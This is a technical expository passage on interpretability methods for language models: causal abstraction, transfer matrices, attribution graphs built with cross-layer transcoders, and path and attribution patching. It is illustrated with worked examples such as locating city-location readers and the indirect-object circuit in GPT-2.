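Boguraev and colleagues built a matrix of this kind for English grammar. In "It was the gazelle that the lion ate", the object of "ate" comes early and leaves a gap after the verb. Questions, relative clauses and several other constructions have similar gaps, and linguists largely agree that they share some structure. The team learned a direction from each of seven constructions in a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and used it to edit sentences of the other six. They then measured how much each edit raised the probability the model assigned to a gap, relative to the effect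 on the construction that supplied the direction.

The edits transferred widely but unevenly. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) reports that directions from common constructions such as wh-questions worked well on rare ones such as topicalisation ("Actually, the boy, the man liked"). Transfer was also stronger when both sentences were about people or both were about things. If the network used exactly one variable, edits should transfer equally well across constructions and types of noun. The matrix therefore supports a partly shared representation, with some parts specific to each construction or type of noun.

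### How flexible the alignment map may be

Distributed alignment search rotates the activations before editing them. The rotation is one kind of alignment map, a reversible function that re-describes the activations so that each of the algorithm's variables has its own coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction also allows maps that aren't rotations, and some networks may store variables in curved or tangled forms that a rotation can't isolate.

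Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is uninformative without some limit on the map between network and algorithm. Under fairly mild assumptions, a suitable map exists between any network and any algorithm that solve the same task. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps enough detail to distinguish all inputs, and that some activation at each layer can produce each output. A flexible enough map can then do the computation in place of the network, by identifying the input from the activation, working out the algorithm's variable, and supplying an activation that leads to the required answer.

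The team also found such maps in practice. One task was to finish sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a small neural network as the map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. But accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but not the conclusion that causal abstraction fails. They allow that a network implements an algorithm under an elaborate map, since the map gives an experimenter control over the network, but such a map may lack explanatory value. A good explanation should predict what happens on inputs not used to find it, and an arbitrary map gives little reason to expect that. On this view, the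 failure on new names is the important result.

Limiting the map to linear functions only partly helps. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that chooses singular and plural verbs correctly. They add one neuron that records the subject's gender, −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, and has no effect on the rest of the model. Suppose the direction *a* is halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls verb number, so that *a* = (1, 1)/√2 in those two coordinates. With "the man" as base and "the woman" as source, the activations differ by (2, 0). The edit adds (1, 1) to the base, which pushes the verb towards the plural although both subjects are singular. It then looks as though the model uses gender to choose the verb.

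The same paper found this pattern in ordinary trained models, using a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the map appeared to locate the "carry the one" step of two-digit addition. Replacing the carry signal in "27 and 64" with one from a sum without a carry could change the answer from 91 to 81. But deleting the two dimensions involved lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so addition hardly depended on them. Other components may have compensated, as list b does for list a.

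The transfer matrix offers some protection against such accidents if the experimenter fits the direction on one query and then freezes it. A direction that combines location information with an unrelated push on the distance answer should not move the country answer to the matching country. If the push did change all the answers consistently, it would be acting on a shared variable. High scores off the diagonal are therefore stronger evidence than high scores on it. Fitting one subspace to all the queries at once removes this protection, because the subspace can include a separate push for each query.

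### Choosing the queries and the controls

The queries should depend on different functions of the variable. If each fare zone has its own ticket colour, an edit that changes the answers about both zone and colour may have changed only a stored zone, which contains much less information than the current stop. Zone and door side are a better pair because neither answer determines the other, so an encoding that determines both must contain more information than either answer alone.

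At least one query should not be used to find the encoding. Boguraev and colleagues, for example, learned a direction from six constructions and tested it on the seventh. Held-out values are useful for the same reason. A direction learned from French and Portuguese cities should also make the model treat a city as Polish.

Any large enough edit can disturb a network's answers, so experimenters compare their edit with edits of the same size in random directions. This control is weaker than it sounds, because most random edits will have little effect. In a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√1600, or 0.025, with any particular reader's weights. The experimenters' edit can therefore have a larger effect than the random ones without being specific to the variable.

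A stricter comparison is to edit a different variable that the network does use. Boguraev and colleagues included subject-verb agreement, which spans a similar distance in the sentence but involves no gap. Their other control used the same pair of possible next words as some of the gap sentences, but the choice depended on whether the verb takes an object. An edit that only made a full stop more likely would have affected this control too. In single-clause sentences, the gap constructions showed significantly more transfer than either control at every position.

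The experimenter should list both the answers that an edit should change and those it should not. If an edit moves the tram passenger from stop 6 to stop 3, the network should still answer that the passenger boarded at stop 2. If that answer changes too, the edit has probably replaced the whole trip rather than just the current stop.

Writing the predictions down in advance matters because the search for an encoding offers many chances of a lucky result. Trying every layer of a 48-layer model at ten token positions gives 480 candidates, before varying anything else. In a 2009 study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. Méloux and colleagues, who take their paper's title from that study, recommend repeating any analysis of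 a trained network on one with the same architecture and random weights. A high score on the random network means that the method can produce the result without any learned variable, so the trained network must score clearly higher.

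## Finding the readers with weights and attribution graphs

A transfer matrix shows which answers change when an experimenter edits an encoding, but not which components caused the change. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons and 25 attention heads in each of its 48 layers, so testing all of them for every query would be slow. Researchers therefore first use the network's weights or a graph of its computation to list candidate readers, then intervene only on those.

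### Projecting a direction onto later weights

The search that needs the least compute uses only the network's weights, without running the network. For an encoding along direction u, the experimenter computes w·u for the input weights w of every later neuron and lists the largest products.

Suppose the residual stream had only four dimensions, and a network used the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) to encode how far west a city is. Three later neurons might compare with u as follows.

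| Neuron | Input weights w | w·u | Cosine with u |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4, 0, 0) | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| B | (4, −3, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (3, 0, 4, 0) | 1.8 | 0.36 |

If the encoding of Lyon has strength 2, it adds 10 to A's input, nothing to B's and 3.6 to C's. Neuron A is therefore a strong candidate reader. Neuron C is a doubtful one because it also reads the third dimension, where a value of −1 would subtract 4 from its input and keep it inactive.

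Testing an attention head requires more than one projection. Multiplying u by the head's value matrix shows whether the head can copy the encoding to later tokens. Multiplying u by the query and key matrices shows whether the encoding can affect which tokens the head attends to.

These products leave out much of what happens when the network runs. Each layer first divides the stream by its overall size, which varies with the prompt. If that size is 4, the contribution to neuron A falls from 10 to 2.5. Ameisen and colleagues note that in many models the stream grows exponentially with depth, so an early signal fades relative to the rest unless later layers amplify it. The same value of w·u can therefore produce a large effect in layer 10 and a small one in layer 40.

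The product w·u also describes only neurons at the same token as the encoding. If the question comes after the city's name, an attention head has to carry the location forward, and it usually writes the location along a different direction, which neuron B might read strongly. An intermediate neuron can also turn the location into something else, such as a distance, which other neurons then read. These indirect readers don't show up in a projection of u.

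Finally, a large network produces matches by chance. If the encoding is in layer 8 of GPT-2 XL, 256,000 neurons come after it. Even if all their weights were random, about 16 of them would have a cosine with u above 0.1 in absolute value, four times the typical size.

### Sparse features in place of the MLPs

Attribution graphs combine the weights with a record of what was active on a particular prompt. The version that Ameisen and colleagues developed at Anthropic starts from a cross-layer transcoder, whose features take over the work of the MLPs. The features of layer ℓ have activations

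a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ),

where x^ℓ is the residual stream at that layer and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The estimated output of the MLP in layer m adds up what all the features in layers 1 to m write to it:

ŷ^m = Σ_{ℓ≤m} W_dec^{ℓ→m} a^ℓ.

The team's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active at a typical token. It leaves 21.7% of the MLP outputs unexplained, by the team's normalised measure of error. The largest transcoder for their 18-layer research model has 10 million features, about 88 of which are active, and leaves 11.5% unexplained.

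Letting a feature write to many layers makes its readers easier to see. The team compared graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, so a list of the first feature's readers would mostly contain other Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged this path into features in layer 1, whose edges lead directly to the components that use the information. However, the cross-layer graph doesn't show that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, which the per-layer graph does.

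### Building a graph for one prompt

Replacing all the MLPs with transcoder features changes many of the model's predictions, so researchers build a corrected version for each prompt they study. They fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. At every layer and token, they also add an error term, which is the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's estimate. The corrected version then reproduces every activation on that prompt exactly. These corrections guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the features compute the answer in the same way as the model.

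With attention and normalisation fixed, the connection between one feature's output and another's input is linear. The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features at each token position, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The edge from source s to target t has the weight

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t},

where a_s is the source's activation and w_{s→t} is the "virtual weight" between the two. The virtual weight adds up all the linear routes from the source's output vectors to the target's input vector, whether along the residual stream or through attention heads. Routes through other features don't count, because those features have nodes and edges of their own.

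Suppose a location feature at the token "Lyon" has activation 4, and one attention head connects it to a distance feature that is active at the end of the question. The connection would have strength 2 at full attention, but the head gives "Lyon" an attention weight of only 0.25, so the virtual weight is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 and the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a token adds 0.3 to the distance feature's input and an error node adds 0.7, the total input is 3, and the location feature supplies two-thirds of it. The error node has no incoming edges, so nobody can trace its share further back.

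Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers take the absolute values of the edges and scale those entering each node to sum to 1. If M is the resulting matrix, its powers give the strength of longer paths, and

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

gives the total influence of each node on every other. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what is left. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Researchers then group features with similar roles into "supernodes". In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. All that mattered for the acronym was that the word starts with D, so the team treated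 the three as one.

### Reading the edges that leave one node

Researchers usually trace a graph backwards from the answer, but to find readers they have to start at the encoding and follow its edges forwards. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a 2026 study that uses the same algorithm, describes how each backward pass from a target gives all the edges into it. The experimenter therefore has to collect the edges leaving the Lyon feature from the results for many targets. Dividing each edge's weight by the total size of its target's inputs then shows how much that target depends on the feature.

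This list should come from the graph before pruning. Pruning keeps only what influences the answer to the current question, so in a graph about distance it may delete a country feature that reads Lyon's location but does not affect the number of kilometres.

The graph also leaves out inactive features, including those that the encoding switches off. If Lyon's location suppresses a feature for Portugal, that feature is a reader but has no node. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of prompts and including every feature that is active in at least one of them. Because vectors pass linearly through the fixed network, an experimenter can also send the source's output vectors forward once and take their inner products with the input vectors of all later features. This gives virtual weights for both active and inactive targets.

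### Combining graphs across queries

An attribution graph for one prompt can show many readers of a feature without showing whether the encoding serves more than one query. Suppose the location feature has thirty outgoing edges in the graph for "How far is Lyon from Warsaw?" All thirty might help produce the distance, while the features that would name the country stay inactive because the question is only about distance.

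In their introduction to a joint report by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses that need further testing. The report calls single-prompt graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A trace can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* shows how much the choice of prompt can matter. The team selected features from a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 should complete with a later year, and then varied the starting year. One influential feature contributed only when the year ended in 11, and another only for years ending in 06 to 14. The team suggests that combining scores from several prompts might filter out these prompt-specific features.

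To measure fan-out, the experimenter holds the state fixed and varies the query. Putting the state first helps, as in "Lyon. Distance from Warsaw:", "Lyon. Direction from Warsaw:" and "Lyon. Country:", because the features at "Lyon" are then identical in all three runs and only their outgoing edges can differ. Token positions no longer line up after the city's name, so the experimenter has to match features there regardless of position.

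*Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses a similar method to find the features behind a fact across several phrasings. It adds up a feature's scores over all the positions in a prompt, divides by that prompt's median, and combines the results Φ₁ to Φ_m from m prompts as

((Φ₁^ρ + … + Φ_m^ρ)/m)^(1/ρ).

Setting ρ to ½ favors features that recur across prompts, and setting it to 2 favors features with a large effect on any one prompt. If one feature scores 1 on each of four prompts and another scores 4 on one prompt and 0 on the rest, both average 1. With ρ = ½, the first scores 1 and the second 0.25. With ρ = 2, the first still scores 1 but the second scores 2. If the prompts are different queries instead of different phrasings, the score with ρ = ½ becomes a measure of fan-out. *Circuit-Diff* discards features whose effects differ in sign between prompts, and this rule would have to change because a location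 can properly raise one answer and lower another.

Some features will appear in every graph because the prompts look alike. The experimenter can identify them by changing the city while keeping the questions the same. Each number below is invented and shows a feature's share of the influence on the answer.

| Feature at the city's name | Distance | Direction | Country | Still active for Lisbon? |
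|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the Rhône | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.22 | No |
| French place | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.35 | No |
| Capitalised name | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | Yes |

Only the first is a good candidate for a shared encoding of location. The second mainly serves one query, and the third responds to any city's name.

Even unrelated tasks share some components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the components behind pairs of tasks in several language models. With one attribution method, RelP, the two tasks shared between 11% and 31% of all the components that either used, and the fraction differed under the other method. Most of the shared components were whole MLP blocks. Sharing a block is weak evidence of a common variable, because two tasks can rely on different neurons in it. A count of shared sources therefore needs to be compared with the count for unrelated queries, using the same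 attribution method and counting features in both cases.

Two graphs can share an encoding without matching everywhere. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) built graphs that explain a probe's output instead of the next word, so they trace where an encoding comes from. For concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, graphs from different prompts varied at the edges, but the features that best predicted the probe's output appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

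### Grouping features before counting them

Exact matching can still miss a shared variable if the transcoder has split it into narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. Similarly, one location might appear as a different feature in each graph. Other researchers had found that language models represent numbers along a helix, but Lindsey and colleagues' joint report describes how transcoders broke this shape into separate features for particular combinations of inputs. A smooth map of city coordinates could break up in the same way.

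Grouping the features first can reunite the pieces, but doing it by hand is slow. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of test prompts, each aimed at one concept. As a control, it compares steering a group with steering the same number of random features spread over the same layers. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) instead uses a language model to group features based on their descriptions. The method found a group for the state in 97 of 100 prompts that require finding a state before naming its capital. *ADAG* (2026) describes each group by both the inputs that drive it and its effects on the output, which is closer to what a search for readers needs.

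Grouping can also make separate features look like one shared variable. Suppose a network has three local features for Lyon, one each for distance, direction and country. An automatic labeller could reasonably call all three "Lyon" and merge them into one supernode with edges to every query, even though each feature serves only one query. The experimenter should therefore check each member's edges before calling the group a shared representation.

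### Readers that decide where to look

Attribution graphs that hold attention patterns fixed show what information a head moved, but not why it attended to those positions. If a component uses a variable only to direct attention, the graph has no edge from the variable to that component.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. A head scores an earlier token by comparing the residual stream there, k, with the stream at the current token, q. The score is qᵀW_QK k, where W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. If each vector is a sum of features, with strengths a_i and b_j and directions f_i and g_j, the score becomes

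Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W_QK g_j),

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features. The method also records how much each head contributes to every edge in the graph.

The team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. Ordinary attribution graphs for both questions had strong edges from features at "banana", but didn't clearly show how the model distinguished the colours. The two questions differed in which heads carried the information. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they clashed. When the team replaced yellow with red only in the input that determined where these heads attended, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished right from wrong statements about 18 + 5, so a search for readers would have missed components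 that serve several kinds of question if it had left out these heads.

This method gives up some of the simplicity of the original graphs. The number of possible chains of heads between two distant features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. To avoid this, the team used sparse autoencoder features at every layer, so effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear. A head's attention also depends on competition between the scores of different tokens, and researchers still have to look for the important cases by hand.

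Training a model further to use fewer attention connections can shorten the search for readers. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this with GPT-2. Explaining 90% of the attribution then took, on average, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of token positions than in the ordinary model.

### Weights that hold for every prompt

Someone who wants all the readers of a feature might prefer to skip the prompts altogether. The part of the virtual weight that runs straight along the residual stream is the same for every input. For source s and target t, it is

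V_{st} = (Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}) · e_t,

where the vectors d_{s,ℓ} are what the source writes to the layers before the target, and e_t is the target's input vector. Listing the large values of V_{st} seems to give every direct reader at once.

Many of these connections do nothing and arise only because the features' directions overlap, which researchers call interference. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games and found many with no clear relation to games. In a larger sample, a significant proportion of even the positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference was their main reason for studying graphs of single prompts.

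One correction is to weight each connection by how often the two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues multiply V_{ij} by E[a_i a_j]/E[a_j], which is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's. If the features are never active together, the result is zero. This correction brought out more meaningful connections for the game feature, but it can also underrate real readers. Suppose a distance feature responds equally to all cities, and a Lyon feature has activation 4 in the 1% of those cases that involve Lyon. The correction multiplies their connection by only 0.04, even if the Lyon feature supplies most of the distance feature's input whenever Lyon comes up. A feature that reliably switches another off would also seem unconnected to it. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that the corrected weights depend on the text used to measure how often features are active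 together.

The other remedy is to examine only the features that are active on a narrow set of prompts, which worked well for two-digit addition. A study of fan-out could likewise examine only the features active on its chosen queries. This would still miss readers that receive the variable through attention.

### How far to trust the graphs

Anthropic's researchers estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some failures are easy to spot because error nodes make up most of the graph. When the team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace what triggered the refusal.

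Two scores measure how much error nodes contribute. The replacement score is the share of the influence from input tokens to output that passes entirely through features, and the completeness score gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs are mostly explained. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for transcoders of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets layers compete for a fixed budget of active features instead of giving each layer the same number. This raised the replacement score from 0.577 to about 0.62 and the completeness score from 0.894 to about 0.902.

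A graph can score perfectly and still describe the wrong computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small network that the researchers understood because they had set its weights themselves. The network's first layer compares two pairs of inputs, and its second layer uses the results to produce the answer. The transcoder reproduced every output, but its first-layer features wrote the final answer, bypassing the intermediate results.

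The training penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers adds roughly √2, or 1.4, to the penalty, whereas two features that each write one such vector add about 2 in total. A network might compute Lyon's location once and use it for three queries, while the graph shows three separate links from the city's name to the answers. Finding no shared encoding in a cross-layer graph is therefore weak evidence that none exists, so it is worth building a second graph with per-layer transcoders. The same paper found that the two types of transcoder sometimes gave sharply different accounts of the same behaviour in real language models.

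The number of readers also depends on whether we count neurons or transcoder features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are essentially single neurons, but it also describes an exception. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three of the active neurons in one layer responded to "red" and also, between them, to "transparent", various colours, and similar-sounding words such as "ted". Some transcoder features combined several neurons into a cleaner signal for red. In such a case, counting neurons would give several partial encodings of red, where counting features might give one.

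Interventions in the original model support the graphs over short distances. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the graphs' predictions. They also made the same small changes in the original model and in its corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew with each further layer. Direct edges are the hardest to test this way. With attention held fixed, changing a source feature will almost certainly change its direct targets as the graph predicts, because the graph and the test use the same linear weights. The informative result is whether the change goes on to affect later features and the answer.

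## Confirming the readers with path patching

Switching off a feature in the original model shows whether it matters, but the change spreads through every later layer. A component that responds may be reacting to a change in an intermediate component rather than to the feature directly. Path patching is a form of activation patching that limits the change to one route, from a chosen component (the sender) to a chosen later one (the receiver).

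### The procedure

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to study attention heads. Suppose the sender is a head that carries a city's location to the end of the clean prompt "Lyon. Distance from Warsaw:", and the receiver is a later head. The test also uses an altered prompt, with "Lisbon" in place of "Lyon". It has five steps.

1. Run the model on both prompts and save all the activations.
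2. Start another run on the clean prompt. Replace the sender's output with its value from the altered prompt, and freeze every other attention head at its clean output.
3. Let the MLPs and the normalisation recompute as usual, and save the input that reaches the receiver.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with nothing frozen, but give the receiver the saved input. Everything after the receiver recomputes.
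5. Compare the model's answer with its answer in the ordinary clean run.

Wang and colleagues measured the answer by its logit difference, which is the logit for Lyon's distance minus the logit for Lisbon's, and averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities.

Freezing the other heads blocks any route that passes through a third head. A route through an MLP still counts as direct, because the MLPs are recomputed. To test whether particular neurons are readers, an experimenter therefore has to freeze the other neurons too.

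The receiver can also be just a head's query, key or value input. Patching the route into the query input alone can reveal a head that uses the location only to direct its attention.

### One sender and three later heads

Suppose the sender writes s = 1 for Lyon and s = 3 for Lisbon. Three later heads compute a = 2s, b = s + a and c = 2a, and the model's final score is y = a + b + c. On the clean run, with Lyon, y = 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. Patching in the sender's Lisbon value everywhere raises y to 6 + 9 + 12 = 27, a total effect of 18.

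| Later head | Clean output | Output with the sender patched everywhere | Output with only the direct route patched | Effect of the direct route on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 12 | 4 | 0 |

Ordinary patching changes head C more than any other head, but C reads A, not the sender. Head B reads both the sender and A, and most of its change also comes through A. Of the 16 points that pass along the route into A, 4 go straight from A to the score and 12 go through B and C.

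The two effects add up to 18 only because this network is linear. If head B multiplied its inputs instead, so that b = s × a, its clean output would be 2. Patching either the direct route from the sender or the route through A alone would raise that output by 4, while patching both together would raise it by 16. Adding the effects measured one route at a time would give only 8, half of the combined effect.

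Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. They write the network out so that every route has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and a residual stream, this gives

y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

Normally all four copies are the same. To test whether the second layer uses what the first one wrote, the experimenter changes only x₃.

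This version can also test a complete list of readers. The experimenter gives the clean input to the listed routes and the altered input to all the others, then measures the average change in the output, U. If T is the average change when every route gets the altered input, the list explains a share 1 − U/T of the behaviour.

The team applied this to induction heads, which continue repeated text by finding an earlier copy of the current token and copying what came after it. In a small attention-only model, the routes in the standard account explained only 28.2% of these heads' effect. Adding routes in which first-layer heads mainly read the token at their own position raised the figure to 48.6%, and the team then looked for more routes. A list of readers can therefore leave out most of the computation even when every reader on it is genuine.

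### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known use of path patching is Wang and colleagues' original study of GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The altered prompts had the same structure but used three unrelated names.

The team worked backwards from the output. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had the largest positive direct effect on the answer. These "name movers" attend to a name and copy it to the output. The team then patched paths into the name movers' queries and found four earlier heads that affect where the name movers attend. Patching the paths from these four heads made the name movers attend more to the repeated name, "John", so these "inhibition heads" normally steer attention away from it. The inhibition heads depend in turn on heads that detect the repetition.

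The final circuit, the set of components the team considered responsible for the behaviour, had 26 heads. It kept 87% of the model's logit difference when the team replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages. The team didn't intervene on the MLPs, so the study describes only how heads pass the information along.

### Screening candidates with gradients

Exact tests become expensive as the number of candidates grows. For each pair of prompts, the first three steps take three runs, which all the receivers can share, and each receiver then needs a final run of its own. With R candidate readers, Q queries and P pairs of prompts per query, the total is

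P × Q × (R + 3).

For 200 candidates, three queries and 200 pairs, this comes to 121,800 runs for a single sender.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. If δ is the change in a component's activation between the two prompts and M is the logit difference, the estimated effect is ∇M · δ, where the gradient ∇M gives the rate at which M changes with the activation. One backward pass through the network supplies the gradients for every component. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same idea to single connections, a method known as edge attribution patching. The estimate for the connection from sender u to receiver v is

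(u's altered output − u's clean output) · (gradient of M with respect to v's input).

In the three-head example this gives exactly 16, 2 and 0, because the network is linear. For each pair, two forward passes and one backward pass cover all the connections, so the 600 pairs above take 1,800 passes. Testing the best 20 candidates exactly would take another 13,800 runs, bringing the total to about an eighth of what testing every connection exactly would take.

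The gradient estimate fails when the effect is far from linear. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens and scores the first higher by x. The first token then receives a share 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) of the attention. If the patch moves x from 6 to −6, that share falls from 99.8% to 0.2%. But the curve is almost flat at x = 6, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 3 percentage points. *AtP* (2024) identifies such saturated attention as one of two main causes of missed components, and recommends recomputing the attention exactly. A count of readers is therefore especially likely to miss heads that use the variable to determine which tokens they attend to. The other cause is that a component's positive and negative effects nearly cancel, so a small error in either can hide the component.

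*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching estimates with exact patching results on 14 model-task pairs. For the five components that mattered most, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. Most of the error came from nonlinear steps later in the network. These steps produce the leading error term, ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. In GPT-2's indirect-object task, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the estimate, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

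Dividing the size of that error term by the size of the estimate gives a warning score. The score is about 6 for the attention example, and Zhang and Wang recommend distrusting estimates that score above 0.3. In one model, this threshold flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Adding the error term to the estimate helps less here, raising the predicted drop from 3 points to only 21. For large changes like this, the paper's method splits the patch into several smaller steps and corrects each one.

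A few exact tests can also improve the estimates for untested components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's estimate tends to be wrong in the same way across prompts of one task. Corrections learned from a few prompts cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a fact-completion task. But a correction learned from distance questions may not work for country questions, so a study of fan-out should measure the errors separately for each query.

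Screening can still miss a real reader. *AtP* suggests patching random subsets of the components left off the shortlist. If patching even large subsets barely changes the answer, the experimenter can put a statistical limit on how much the shortlist missed.

### Choices that change the answer

A reader can look essential or irrelevant depending on which run the test starts from. The procedure above starts from a run on Lyon and removes the information about Lyon. The reverse test starts from a run on Lisbon and inserts the activation from the Lyon run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why the results can differ.

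Suppose one head carries a city's latitude, another carries its longitude, and a neuron fires for France only if both are in range. Replacing either of Lyon's coordinates with Lisbon's gives a point in the sea, so the neuron stops firing. Inserting only one of Lyon's coordinates into the run on Lisbon also gives a point in the sea, so the neuron doesn't fire and neither head seems to matter. If each head instead carried the whole location and either was enough, inserting one would make the neuron fire and removing one would do nothing. Some networks also have backup heads that take over when another head fails, so an experimenter should test both removal and insertion.

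The altered prompt determines which variable the test can detect. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, "The Colosseum is in", replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre finds the components that deal with the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian finds those that deal with the language. Similarly, replacing Lyon with Marseille could reveal readers for distance, but it can't reveal those for country, because the right answer is France in both cases.

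An experimenter can also replace an activation with zero or with its average over many prompts. Zero is an arbitrary value that later components may never have received, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. An average preserves whatever its prompts have in common. Averaging over the original prompts would have kept the information that one name was repeated, so Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names. Similarly, averaging an activation over prompts about French cities could leave the answer "France" intact and hide the components that read the country. Using the value from a single city in another country avoids this.

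Probability and logit difference can rank the same components differently. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers and the correct one leads by 5 logits, a probability of 99.3%. Removing a reader that adds 3 logits to this lead lowers the probability to 88.1%, a drop of 11 percentage points. Removing an equally strong reader that subtracts 3 logits raises it from 99.3% by only 0.6 points. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that probability can miss such negative components. In GPT-2 XL, the two metrics also differed on which tokens mattered for recalling a fact.

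The logit difference compares only two answers. If an edit makes the model answer "Spain", the difference between "France" and "Portugal" may hardly change, so it is safer to record the model's top answer as well. When comparing queries, the experimenter should also divide each effect by the effect of changing the city in the prompt, because a change of 2 logits may be most of that full effect for one query and a small part of it for another.

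### Overlapping circuits are weaker evidence

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to find a circuit for each query and count the components the circuits share. The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either one.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) used path patching to make this comparison in GPT-2 Medium. One task was to identify the indirect object, and the other listed three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one. Of the 32 most important heads across the two tasks, 25 (78%) were in both circuits. Mostly the same heads copied the name in the first task and the colour in the second. The circuits differed mainly in how these heads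 were directed. Inhibition heads directed them away from the repeated name in the first task, while "content gatherer" heads directed them to the object the question was about in the second.

The model got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of suppressing the wrong ones. Adjusting four heads to act as they do in the name task raised accuracy to 93.7%, and the later copying heads changed as expected from the name circuit. This is much better evidence of shared machinery than the 78%, because it confirms a prediction about an intervention. But the two tasks share a procedure for choosing among options, not a variable, since the name "Mary" and the colour of a pencil are different facts that pass through the same heads.

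*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found shared components even between unrelated tasks. It also tested whether a circuit recurs across examples of its own task, and whether removing it hurts that task more than removing another task's circuit does. The study used five language models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. It built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, using the top 10% of components. It then combined the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits into one circuit for the task.

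| | Heads and whole MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
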